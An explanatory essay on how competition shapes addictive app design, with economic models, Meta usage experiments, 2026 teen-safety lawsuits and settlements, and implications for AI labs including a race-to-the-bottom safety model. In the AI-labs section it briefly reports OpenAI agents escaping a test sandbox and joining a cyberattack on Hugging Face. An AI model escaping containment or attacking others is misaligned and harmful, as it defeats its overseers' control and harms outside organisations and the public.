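OpenAI declared its "Code Orange" because it feared losing users to competitors. A company that makes its product less compelling will lose some use even without competitors, since people can sleep or read instead. Competitors can increase that loss by offering something similar. They can also reduce the benefit to users, if people who leave the less compelling app spend the time on one that is worse for them.

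*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show when competition fails to help users overall, even though a company that treats users badly might be expected to lose them.

### A model of addictive apps

In the model, several free apps each choose a level of addictiveness, d. Addictiveness covers anything that keeps people on an app longer while making the service worse, such as infinite scrolling or intrusive notifications. A single user, who represents everyone, sees how addictive each app is, decides which to join, then divides their time among them. An app earns more revenue when the user spends more time on it.

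Suppose the user spends a_k minutes on app k, whose addictiveness is d_k. Adding up all the apps they have joined, their overall benefit is

Σ u(a_k, d_k) − C(Σ a_k).

Here u is the benefit from each app, and C is the value of what the user could otherwise have done with the total time. The user has a fixed amount of time, A.

The central assumption concerns u. For any given amount of time, a more addictive app gives the user less benefit in total, but one more minute on it adds more. Ichihashi and Kim give an example of a function with both properties:

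u(a, d) = 1 − e^(−ρ(a − d)),

where ρ is a positive number that sets how quickly people have had enough. The user has to spend d minutes on the app just to break even. After an hour they are only as satisfied as they would have been d minutes earlier on a harmless app, so they want the next minute more. Habits can work like this. Someone who has got used to an app may need more of it to feel the same satisfaction.

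Each company would like to make its app more addictive, because people who have already joined would spend more time on it. But users can foresee this and refuse to join. When there are two or more apps, each company therefore makes its app more addictive until users are only just willing to join.

Whether competition helps users depends on how scarce their time is. Suppose a user has so little free time that they would spend all of it on a single app even if it weren't addictive. An app without rivals then has nothing to gain from addictive features. If a second app arrives, each can take time from the other, so both become addictive and the user ends up worse off than with one app.

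When a user has plenty of free time, an app without rivals becomes so addictive that the user gets no net benefit from joining. Competition can then help, because the user can drop a bad app and still have another. Adding apps has much the same effect as reducing the user's free time, since more companies compete for the same hours.

### Two apps and two hours

A made-up example uses the function above with ρ = 1/240. It measures benefits in points, and one app can provide at most 100. The user has two free hours a day, and each minute spent on other activities is worth about 0.2 points.

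If neither app A nor app B is addictive, the user spends an hour on each. If B then adds features that raise its addictiveness to 12, the user divides the time so that the last minute on each app is worth the same. This happens when B gets 12 minutes more than A, so A gets 54 minutes and B gets 66.

| Situation | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | User's net benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither app is addictive | 60 | 60 | 19 |
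| Only B is addictive | 54 | 66 | 15 |
| Both are addictive | 60 | 60 | 11 |
| A has no rival and isn't addictive | 120 | – | 14 |

The apps end up in the third situation. Neither goes much above 12, because the user would then drop one of them. They get exactly as much of the user's time as they would if neither were addictive, but the user loses about two-fifths of the benefit and would even be better off with only one app. If only one app removed its addictive features, it would lose a tenth of its time with the user to its rival. The same trap appears in models of AI companies racing one another.

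If the user has four free hours instead of two, the result reverses. An app without rivals would raise its addictiveness to about 74 and leave the user with 0 points. Two competing apps would stop at about 39 and leave the user with 7 points. In this example, competition helps the user when they have more than about three and a quarter free hours.

An app without rivals gets the user's whole two hours whether or not it is addictive, so it has no strong reason to choose either. Ichihashi and Kim assume that it then does what is best for the user, but they show that they don't need this assumption if addictive features cost something to build, as they usually do.

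If those features are expensive enough, competing apps would also make more money by agreeing on a maximum level of addictiveness. Otherwise, each would pay engineers to win minutes that its rivals were paying their own engineers to win back. The paper suggests hiding like counts as one measure companies could adopt together. Instagram tested it alone and lost about 1% of its revenue.

### Limits on use and paid services

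A government that can't control how apps are designed might limit how long people use them. In the model, the right limit on total time makes an app without rivals completely harmless, because extra addictiveness no longer gains it any minutes. With two or more apps, no limit can achieve this, because they still compete for shares of the allowed time. A limit can still reduce the harm. In the example, cutting the user's time from four hours to two lowers each app's addictiveness from 39 to 12 and raises the user's benefit from 7 points to 11.

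A separate limit for each app works better. If the user may spend at most 60 minutes on each, app B can't take time from app A, and neither company has a reason to make its app addictive. But in the model, nobody chooses to set their own limit, because one person's limit has no effect on how a company designs its app. Everyone could gain if they all set one. Optional time limits, such as TikTok's, may help the people who use them without giving the company any reason to change its product.

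Charging a flat fee also removes an app's reason to be addictive, because its income no longer depends on how long people use it. But this can leave users worse off. In the two-hour example, each app would drop its addictive features and charge the equivalent of about 5 points, leaving the user with 9.5 points, compared with 11 from the free, addictive apps. This is because someone who drops one addictive app gains a lot by spending the time on the other, so free apps have to offer more to keep the user on both.

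In the model, users decide only once whether to join, knowing exactly how addictive each app is, whereas chatbot subscribers decide every month whether to renew. Flattery can therefore be profitable even without advertising.

### When an addictive rival leads to fewer ads

People can also leave a service after trying it, and a company that fears this may treat them better. Calvano and colleagues model this kind of disengagement, using a hypothetical example about Instagram. A moderately interested user opens Instagram on 60% of days and a very interested one on 90%. Each visit normally earns Instagram one unit of revenue. Instagram can also make a moderately interested user very interested by giving up six units of revenue once, for instance by showing fewer ads.

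Instagram values each day's revenue at 95% of the previous day's. If it leaves the user moderately interested, its total revenue is worth 12.4 units. Raising the user's interest would bring in more visits, but the total after subtracting the six units is only 12.1, so Instagram keeps the ads.

Now suppose Instagram's competitors become more addictive. Anyone who skips Instagram for a day may get hooked on something else, and is only half as likely to open Instagram the next day. Leaving the user moderately interested is now worth 9.4 units, while raising their interest is worth 10.7, so Instagram shows fewer ads. It earns less than before, but the user now opens it on more than 80% of days.

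The original options were almost equally profitable, so a small change could alter the decision. With the other numbers unchanged, the rivals alter it only if raising the user's interest costs between about 5.7 and 7.3 units. It is also unclear whether the user benefits, because Calvano and colleagues describe the very interested user as "addicted". In this example, Instagram shows fewer ads, which is pleasant for the user, in order to create a stronger habit.

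Real users don't respond much to ads. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the holdout groups to whom Meta shows no ads, and found that ads reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 9% and on Instagram by 4%. If removing every ad would increase use so little, a modest cut would do little to help a platform compete with an addictive rival. The effect could be larger if everyone saw fewer ads, since people would also find their friends on the app more often.

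Chasing engagement may also fail because of how creators respond. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations and can attract engagement through either quality or tricks such as clickbait. Users ignore content that is worse than their alternative. Once creators adapt, a platform that ranks by engagement can get less engagement than one that ranks by quality, and its users can be worse off than with random recommendations.

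Immorlica and colleagues suggest that such a platform might struggle to keep its users in a competitive market, but this is an inference because their model has only one platform. They also acknowledge that a platform can't always measure quality, so the alternative is harder than it looks.

### What decides whether competition helps

The two sides of this argument assume different things about users. Ichihashi and Kim assume people can join as many apps as they like, so an app can be fairly unpleasant and still take a share of their time. If people could join only one, every app would have to be harmless to win them. Someone with Instagram, TikTok and YouTube on the same phone fits the first case, while someone who pays for a single chatbot is closer to the second.

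People may stay with a poor service because everyone else is there. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (Zhang, 2025) models users who each choose one platform and care about both its quality and its size. In the model, heavy advertising drives away the users who care most about quality, yet one platform can still take the whole market.

Whether a company holds back also depends on when people notice that its service is bad for them. They may notice before joining, as in the addictive-apps model, or only after weeks of use, as in the disengagement model. If they never notice, the company has little reason to hold back under either model.

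Finally, a feature that keeps people on an app longer may be good for them. In a version of Ichihashi and Kim's model where such features also make people more willing to join, competition always improves the service. Companies and their critics often disagree about whether a particular feature is of this kind.

The scarcity of time is easier to study. Time is scarce in the sense that makes competition harmful if an app can gain minutes only by taking them from other apps. An app that takes them mostly from sleep, television and conversation has a reason to be addictive even without rivals.

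### Measuring where lost minutes go

Economists measure this with the diversion ratio, the share of the time one service loses that goes to a particular rival or activity. Suppose a company gives up two minutes a day per user, about what Facebook lost when it showed fewer viral videos in 2017. If the diversion ratio to rival apps is 0.3, 0.6 of those minutes go to them. If those apps are just as bad for people, users benefit only as much as they would from spending 1.4 fewer minutes a day on such apps. In the two-hour example the ratio was 1, because B gained all six minutes that A lost.

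The company loses two minutes whatever the ratio is, but users gain less from its restraint when the ratio is high, which weakens the case for acting alone.

In 2020, chronological feeds cut time spent by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, which gives an idea of how much engagement a company can lose. Some users moved to TikTok and YouTube.

The new feeds weren't clearly better for users, so these losses don't measure how much engagement a platform would give up by protecting them. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), the study of those experiments, found that people saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both apps. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the share of untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The usual feeds had rules that ranked such material lower. A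 company that kept those rules while reducing the weight on predicted engagement would probably lose less of its users' time and protect them better.

### Paying people to use Facebook and Instagram less

The most detailed estimates of diversion come from the monopoly case's payment experiment, which Goodman and colleagues ran in the summer of 2023. They recruited 3,500 Facebook users and 2,768 Instagram users with Android phones, and installed an app that recorded how long each person spent on every other app. For four weeks, a random half of each group could earn $4 for every hour they cut from their use. The others received a fixed payment for taking part.

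People paid to avoid Facebook used it for about 30 minutes a day, compared with 80 minutes in the control group. On Instagram the figures were 17 and 51 minutes. The researchers then weighted the results to represent Meta's users as a whole and calculated how people spent the freed time.

| Where the time went | From Facebook | From Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the phone | 39% | 29% |
| YouTube | 8% | 19% |
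| TikTok | 5% | 10% |
| Snapchat | 1% | 2% |
| Meta's other app (Instagram or Facebook) | 5% | 13% |
| Web browsers | 10% | 18% |
| Games | 14% | 3% |
| Other apps | 18% | 5% |

The combined diversion ratio to YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat is about 0.14 for Facebook and 0.32 for Instagram, so if Instagram gave up two minutes of use, these three rivals would gain about 38 seconds. The true figure may be higher, because people can also watch YouTube in a browser or on a television, and the experiment counted time on other devices as time away from the phone.

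The estimates are also imprecise, and the share of freed Instagram time that people spent off their phones could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to nearly 60%. But for Facebook the share was probably at least a fifth, so time isn't as scarce as in the two-hour example. If Facebook were less addictive, its rivals wouldn't get all the time it freed.

The researchers had worked for Meta in the monopoly case, where the company wanted to show that it competed with many kinds of app, but Meta didn't fund the paper. The FTC (2025) argued in court that TikTok and YouTube were not reasonable substitutes for Meta's apps. An independent experiment in *Market Definition in the Attention Economy* gives some support to the broader pattern. The economist Guy Aridor shut off Instagram or YouTube on people's phones. Goodman and colleagues report that the 366 students in his experiment moved considerable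 time to offline activities and to Facebook, though the small sample made his estimates noisy.

Applying these ratios to restraint raises a more basic problem. Someone who is paid to use Instagram less may read a book, whereas someone who finds Instagram dull may open TikTok because they still want to be entertained. In the model used by Goodman and colleagues, a payment and a change in the number of ads produce the same diversion ratio because both work like a price on each minute. Changing how compelling the videos are may not work that way. Finding out would take a similar phone-tracking experiment with a less engaging feed instead of a payment.

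Meta also recovers some of the engagement it gives up. About 13% of the time people stopped spending on Instagram went to Facebook, so Meta should lose slightly less from restraint on Instagram than an independent owner would. Common ownership may also lead Meta to show fewer ads, because showing fewer on one app raises advertisers' demand for the other. Goodman and colleagues estimate that separating the two companies could increase ads by 3.7% on Facebook and 9.8% on Instagram, if advertisers would switch between the apps in proportion to their market shares. The researchers had no data on how readily advertisers would switch, and the result suited Meta, which was fighting such a separation.

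### When a whole app disappears

An experiment that changes one person's behaviour doesn't change their friends' behaviour, but people may move together when everybody loses an app at once. After India banned TikTok in 2020, Indians' time on Facebook rose by over 60% and their use of Instagram roughly doubled, compared with statistical estimates of what would have happened otherwise. PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta* takes these figures from the court's findings. When TikTok briefly went offline in the United States in January 2025, the largest share of the time it lost went to Facebook, according to the ruling as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Key Excerpts Meta Wins Bout With FTC Over Instagram WhatsApp Deals*.

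These increases compare the extra time with what people had previously spent on Meta's apps, not with what TikTok lost, so they aren't diversion ratios. A ban is also much more drastic than a protective change, which leaves the app available. But the increases show that Meta and TikTok can gain a great deal from each other's losses, and that Meta had good reason to worry when TikTok was growing.

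### TikTok and Reels

Meta responded to TikTok by bringing recommended video back as Reels. It had cut viral video on Facebook less than three years earlier, but with TikTok as a rival, a similar choice would have meant losing far more engagement. In Meta's own experiment, Reels raised time spent on Instagram by 48%, so without it users would have spent about a third less time there.

Judge Boasberg concluded that people were moving "massive amounts of time" to TikTok and YouTube, and that this had "forced Meta to invest gobs of cash to keep up", as quoted in *Meta wins monopoly trial, convinces judge that social networking is dead*. Meta was willing to show fewer ads in Reels at first, which resembles what the disengagement model predicts. The model would also be right about the likely motive, which was to get people to watch more.

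It is harder to say whether users were better off. In the addictive-apps model, a harmful feature makes people less willing to join. Reels instead made Instagram users slightly less likely to leave, which suggests they liked it. Boasberg found it impossible to believe that people would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years ago.

But the experiment compared people with and without Reels while both groups had access to TikTok. It didn't test whether they would have preferred a world in which no app had an endless supply of short videos. In the two-hour example, A gains by following B once B has become addictive, though everyone could be better off if neither had become addictive. Goodman and colleagues cite research by Bursztyn and others, which found that the value people placed on alternative apps rose more when everyone lost TikTok than when one person did. Experiments on individuals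 may therefore be a poor guide to what people would choose together.

By the time of the ruling, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all offered recommendation algorithms, video sharing and direct messages, and the court found these features largely identical across the four platforms (Holland & Knight, 2025). Someone who wanted a feed without short videos had few large services to choose from.

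### Pinterest's different bet

That should leave room for a company that offers something else. Pinterest, where people collect pictures of things they might make, wear or buy, says making teenagers' accounts private and ranking on signals other than engagement helped it grow. If so, it avoided the loss that Instagram's growth team predicted from private accounts.

The claim is Pinterest's own, and growth in total users can't establish it. Pinterest might have grown for other reasons, or grown faster without the restrictions. A holdout group that kept the old ranking for a year would provide much better evidence.

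The part about ranking is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom worked at Pinterest, found that platforms can increase retention by adding measures of quality and survey answers to predicted engagement. Pinterest was not alone in trying this, since five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used surveys about individual posts. But the surveys are a weak signal. One platform said its predictions of users' answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with their actual answers.

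Private accounts may also hurt Pinterest's business less than they would hurt Instagram's. Teenagers usually want followers when they post selfies, but they don't need them to save ideas for a bedroom. And an advertiser selling desks may value a short visit from someone looking for a desk more than an hour of idle scrolling. Pinterest and Instagram's growth team could therefore both have been right about their own businesses.

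## Courts, regulators and rules that bind every firm

In August 2026 Bryan Biedscheid, a New Mexico judge, likened Facebook and Instagram to factories whose pollution is psychological harm to the children who use them. A factory that doesn't pay for the damage its smoke does has little reason to fit a filter, and if it fits one anyway, a rival without one can undercut it. Courts can give the factory a reason by holding it liable for the damage, and lawmakers can remove the rival's advantage by requiring every factory to fit a filter. Social media companies now face both kinds of pressure.

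### What juries have charged Meta

Two juries found against Meta in two days in March 2026. On March 24, a New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties for knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had contributed substantially to the harm suffered by a 20-year-old woman who said she had been hooked on social media since childhood. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay $2.1 million of the punitive damages and YouTube $0.9 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

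A law known as Section 230 shields American platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the trial judge refused in June to order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July. If the appeal courts decide that Section 230 covers these features too, much of the pressure on platforms to change their designs will disappear.

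Other plaintiffs have settled. NE Herald's *Meta, TikTok and YouTube to pay millions* cites a Bloomberg report that a Kentucky school district with an annual budget of about $25 million will receive $9 million from Meta, $8 million each from Snap and TikTok, and just over $2 million from YouTube. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with a teenager in October, during another trial.

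For comparison, one design change that Meta considered, making teenagers' accounts private, might have cost it roughly $525 million a year. Another, hiding like counts for everyone, reduced Instagram's revenue by 1.0% in a test, and 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue is about $2 billion.

| What Meta has to pay | Amount | Number needed to equal $525 million | Number needed to equal $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
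| Its 70% share of the Los Angeles award | $4.2 million | 125 | 476 |
| The Kentucky school district's settlement | $9 million | 58 | 222 |
| The New Mexico jury's penalties | $375 million | 1.4 | 5.3 |

One injured user can therefore do very little to change Meta's financial incentives, but a state can change them a lot. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, so several hundred awards are also possible. If 2,000 people each won as much as the Los Angeles plaintiff, Meta would owe $8.4 billion, about what it would lose if its revenue were 1% lower for four years. Most would probably get less, since lawyers tend to choose strong cases for the first trials.

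Liability gives a company a reason to change its design only if it expects to be sued and lose. In 2020, a manager at Meta who weighed $525 million a year against lawsuits that nobody had yet won would have concluded that waiting was cheaper. A company owes damages for past harm whatever it does next, so only the risk of future damages is an incentive to make its design safer.

The largest award was for misleading consumers about privacy, not for product design. A New Mexico jury found against Meta in October 2026, and Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026) reports an award of $25 billion, more than Meta agreed to pay 47 states over harm to children. The verdict gives companies a strong reason to be careful about what they promise, but a company could avoid that kind of liability by promising less, without changing its product.

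### Courts begin to set the design

Judge Biedscheid added $567 million to the New Mexico jury's penalties against Meta. He also ordered the company to limit under-18s in the state to 90 hours a month, restrict its AI chatbots and display warnings. The measures would run for five years (Sinkewicz, 2026, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*). But Meta had no deadline to introduce them and planned to appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

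A limit of ninety hours a month is three hours a day. Meta projected that average Instagram use in 2026 would be 46 minutes a day, so the limit would affect only very heavy users.

The settlement with the states goes further. Meta reached it on 26 August 2026, eight days after a trial began in Oakland, and admitted no wrongdoing. The judge signed it the same day, which gave Meta six months to change its products, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The main terms for under-18s are:

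- two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined
- no access to feeds between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, except for direct messages and security or safety alerts
- prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use
- like counts hidden by default.

Meta could have hidden teenagers' like counts by default after its 2019 test.

The time limit is less strict than some officials suggested. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) calls it a "hard cap", but Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says a parent can let a teenager turn it off. The limit also exempts direct messages. Still, teenagers need a parent's permission to turn it off, whereas they could dismiss TikTok's 60-minute limit themselves.

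Meta would also need a court's permission to drop the limit. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) stresses that the restrictions are legally binding and don't depend on company policy. By contrast, Meta ended its demotion of political posts with a single announcement in January 2025.

Meta put the full payment at about $18 billion, including a separate settlement with Texas, of which about $12.7 billion is certain. Spread evenly over ten years, the certain part is $1.27 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta expected to record an expense of about $10 billion, which is roughly what those payments are worth today at an interest rate of 5%. Meta could clearly afford this, but the amount is more than twice the estimated annual cost of the private accounts it had rejected.

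Jennifer King of Stanford University noted that the Meta settlement doesn't deal with infinite scroll, and Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, thought it relied too much on parents. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that an independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff and raw data, but the auditor's recommendations won't be binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, said the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The auditor may therefore learn how much a two-hour limit reduces engagement and whether it helps teenagers, without parents or other companies finding out.

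### A bounty on rivals

Meta will pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok introduce a one-hour daily limit, a nighttime block and age checks, and make matching payments to the states. If Snapchat joins them, and all three adopt comparable terms, Meta's limit will fall to one hour on each platform and last ten years instead of five. A teenager who splits two hours evenly between Instagram and Facebook might notice no difference, but one who uses only Instagram would lose half the allowance.

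Meta justified the condition by saying that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another", which overstates the evidence. When Goodman and colleagues paid people to use Instagram less, about 29% of the time they freed went to YouTube and TikTok, and a similar share went to activities away from the phone. Teenagers may move more of their time to other apps than the people in that experiment did, but probably not all of it.

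A made-up example shows what a rule that binds every firm can achieve. Suppose Instagram and TikTok could each free ten minutes of a teenager's day by making their feeds less compelling, and that the teenager would spend 30% of the time freed from either app on the other.

| Who changes the feed | Instagram's loss | TikTok's loss | Time the teenager gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram only | 10 minutes | Gains 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
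| Both | 7 minutes | 7 minutes | 14 minutes |

If a rule binds every firm, Instagram loses less of the teenager's time than if it made the change alone, and the teenager benefits twice as much. Instagram still loses seven minutes, so it would have a reason to oppose the rule unless it expected something worse without it.

The same rule can also reduce time spent on one company's app much more than on another's. Before TikTok introduced its own prompt, a strict one-hour limit would have cut teenagers' time on the app by at least 45%. Instagram's projected average across users of all ages is 46 minutes, already below the limit. Meta may sincerely want a common standard, but the one it has proposed would probably hurt TikTok more.

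Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the $5.3 billion a "bounty" and finds no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose specific rules on its competitors. The states now have a financial reason to prefer Meta's rules to others that might protect children better. This objection is serious even if Meta's rules turn out to be good.

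TikTok has since made a similar deal, settling with Alabama in September 2026 for $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller found that its product changes resemble Meta's and are sometimes worded identically. But in late November, researchers were still saying that the Meta deal would work only if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat signed on (Spangler, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*).

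### Australia's age limit and China's gaming hours

A legislature can make competing companies follow the same rule without paying them to do so. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. A company that fails to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face no penalty.

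In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, nearly two for each of the country's roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. This shows that the companies did a great deal to comply, but the figure doesn't measure how many children kept an account the software missed or opened another with a false date of birth. Children who lost a YouTube account can also still watch videos without one.

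Downloads of some smaller apps rose when the law took effect, but the regulator's head, Julie Inman Grant, said that usage had not risen to match. This is mildly encouraging. An app is dull if a teenager's friends aren't on it, and a ban that covers all the popular services at once leaves them no obvious place to regroup. But these figures cover only the first few weeks, and friends may take longer to settle on a new app.

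In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days, and since September 2021 it has allowed them to play only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent, the country's largest games company, reported that minors' share of the time spent on its games in China fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later, and that their share of spending fell from 4.8% to 1.1%.

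Tencent could bear this because adults supplied nearly all of its income and its domestic rivals faced the same rule. Its figures probably overstate the fall in children's play, since a child who borrows a grandparent's account counts as an adult. David Zendle and colleagues analysed billions of hours of Chinese gaming and found no sign that heavy play became less common after the 2019 limits. Their data didn't include players' ages, so they can't rule out a fall among children offset by a rise among adults.

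### Who pays for a common rule

Age limits require a company to find out who is a child, which usually means checking adults too. Huamani and Schuettler report that American privacy law prevents Meta from using age-verification tools on children under 13, so a court that wants Meta to find these children can't order it to collect the data that might identify them. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Huamani and Schuettler that age checks can protect privacy but that this "is not easy".

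Meta wants app stores to verify users' ages and pass the information on to apps. This could spare people from proving their age to every app separately. It would also shift much of the expense and responsibility to Apple and Google.

Rules that apply to every firm can favour large ones, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on size. If an age-checking system cost $20 million a year to run, it would take 0.01% of Meta's revenue, but it could bankrupt a start-up with a better idea for a teenagers' app. Lawmakers can exempt small services, but some teenagers will then move to them.

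In Australia the law left out messaging and gaming services, which some teenagers already used to talk to strangers.

Laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners, have so far required much less. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell users they are talking to software. In California, a chatbot must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. A teenager who chats for two hours every night might never see the reminder. Companies should be able to comply while losing very little use, so a company that wants to go further gets little protection from its rivals.

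### Do companies act only when forced?

The dates give some support to the claim that they do.

| Change | Legal pressure beforehand |
|---|---|
| Facebook cuts viral video, late 2017 | No law or lawsuit required it |
| Instagram makes new accounts of younger teenagers private, July 2021 | A British code required protective defaults for children by September 2021 |
| Instagram introduces Teen Accounts, September 2024 | Dozens of states had sued Meta in 2023 |
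| OpenAI withdraws its most flattering model, April 2025 | The first lawsuit blaming ChatGPT for a user's death came in August 2025 |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, announced October 2025 | A family had sued a year earlier, and senators had proposed a ban the day before |
| Meta accepts a daily time limit, August 2026 | A trial had begun the previous week |

Facebook and OpenAI acted without a legal order, so the claim is too strong. But neither gave up much engagement. The restrictions on minors, which could have driven users away permanently, all came after a lawsuit or shortly before a legal deadline.

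The order of events can't prove that the law caused the companies' changes. By 2024 so many people were suing the large platforms that almost any new protection would have come after a lawsuit. Character.AI must have planned its ban before the senators published their bill. Parents' anger could have led to the lawsuits, the laws and the companies' changes.

Where a company applies a protection is better evidence of whether it would have chosen it freely. Meta says its new limits will apply in the participating US states and territories. It has called them a new industry standard and could offer them to teenagers in Canada without a court order. Limiting them to places where it signed an agreement suggests that it would not have adopted them voluntarily. Roblox, by contrast, made age checks mandatory for chat worldwide, including in countries where no law or settlement required them, and kept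 them there after its sales forecast fell.

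## What the cases imply for safety decisions at AI labs

Roblox could measure how much its bookings fell after it put chat behind an age check. A frontier lab that spends two more months testing a model loses sales that never appear in its accounts, because the model isn't on the market yet. Labs can also give up useful features, lose customers by refusing their requests, and slow their research by stopping a training run.

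Safety restrictions at AI labs often benefit people other than the users they restrict. When Instagram tested hiding like counts, the users who lost the counts were also the ones who might feel better without them. But when a lab stops its chatbot from helping with cyberattacks, a security engineer with a legitimate question gets a worse answer, and the hospital that avoids an attack may never have been a customer.

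### How labs differ from platforms

A lab can run a launch test on some safety changes, such as stricter refusals, and see how many subscribers cancel. It can't test a release date this way, because the model comes out once for everybody. Suppose a new model would earn an extra $300 million a month until rivals overtake it six months from now. A two-month delay would cost the lab $600 million, a third of the total. But if the rivals also take two months longer, the lab still gets its six months and loses very little. The lab can't see its rivals' plans, so even its managers have to guess at the loss.

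The benefits of safety work are also harder to see than those of Facebook's cut in notifications. They are mostly accidents that don't happen, and a lab that has had no accidents can't easily tell whether its care prevented them or it was just lucky.

The accidents that do happen are easier to count. In July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of a sandbox, the closed environment in which the company tests unreleased models. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and tightened its controls. On 20 September another agent escaped and OpenAI paused training again, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The company won't restart the training run that produced the second escape, according to the Beijing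 business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). Better network controls at the start would probably have cost much less than the two pauses and the abandoned run.

Outsiders can see very little of this work. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, but no customer could have noticed the hole in OpenAI's sandbox. A lab can cut a month from its testing without visibly changing the product, so customers can't reward careful labs or punish careless ones until something goes wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a partial remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), committing his company to give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access employees have. Some banking regulators already work inside banks in this way.

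The largest difference is that AI labs' products can hurt people who don't use them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and affected government websites in the United States and Australia. People who depend on those websites can't protect themselves by cancelling a ChatGPT subscription. Judge Biedscheid's comparison with a polluting factory therefore fits AI labs even better than it fits Facebook, since parents can try to keep a child off Facebook.

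### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition could make labs careless. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

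The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The risk depends only on the winner's safety level, not on how careful the losers were.

A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

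Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

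se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With µ = 2 and e = 1, teams in a two-team race choose complete safety. In a five-team race, they choose a safety level of only 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win without taking risks, so it has less to lose by taking them.

Teams are usually less careful when they know more about capabilities. Suppose every team knows that the leader has a capability of 1.5 and the runner-up 1.1. With e = 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4, the size of its lead. If it were more careful, the runner-up could win by dropping its own precautions. With e = 0.5, the leader can choose 0.8, because the runner-up would have to cut its safety to 0.4 to draw level and would do just as well by letting the leader win.

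These are the chances of disaster that the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give when µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams nearly always increases the danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that situation only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

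The model assumes one race with one winner, but real labs release new AI systems every few months, and the second-best lab still has customers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. Smaller accidents mostly hurt people outside the lab, so a lab has even less reason to prevent them than the model implies.

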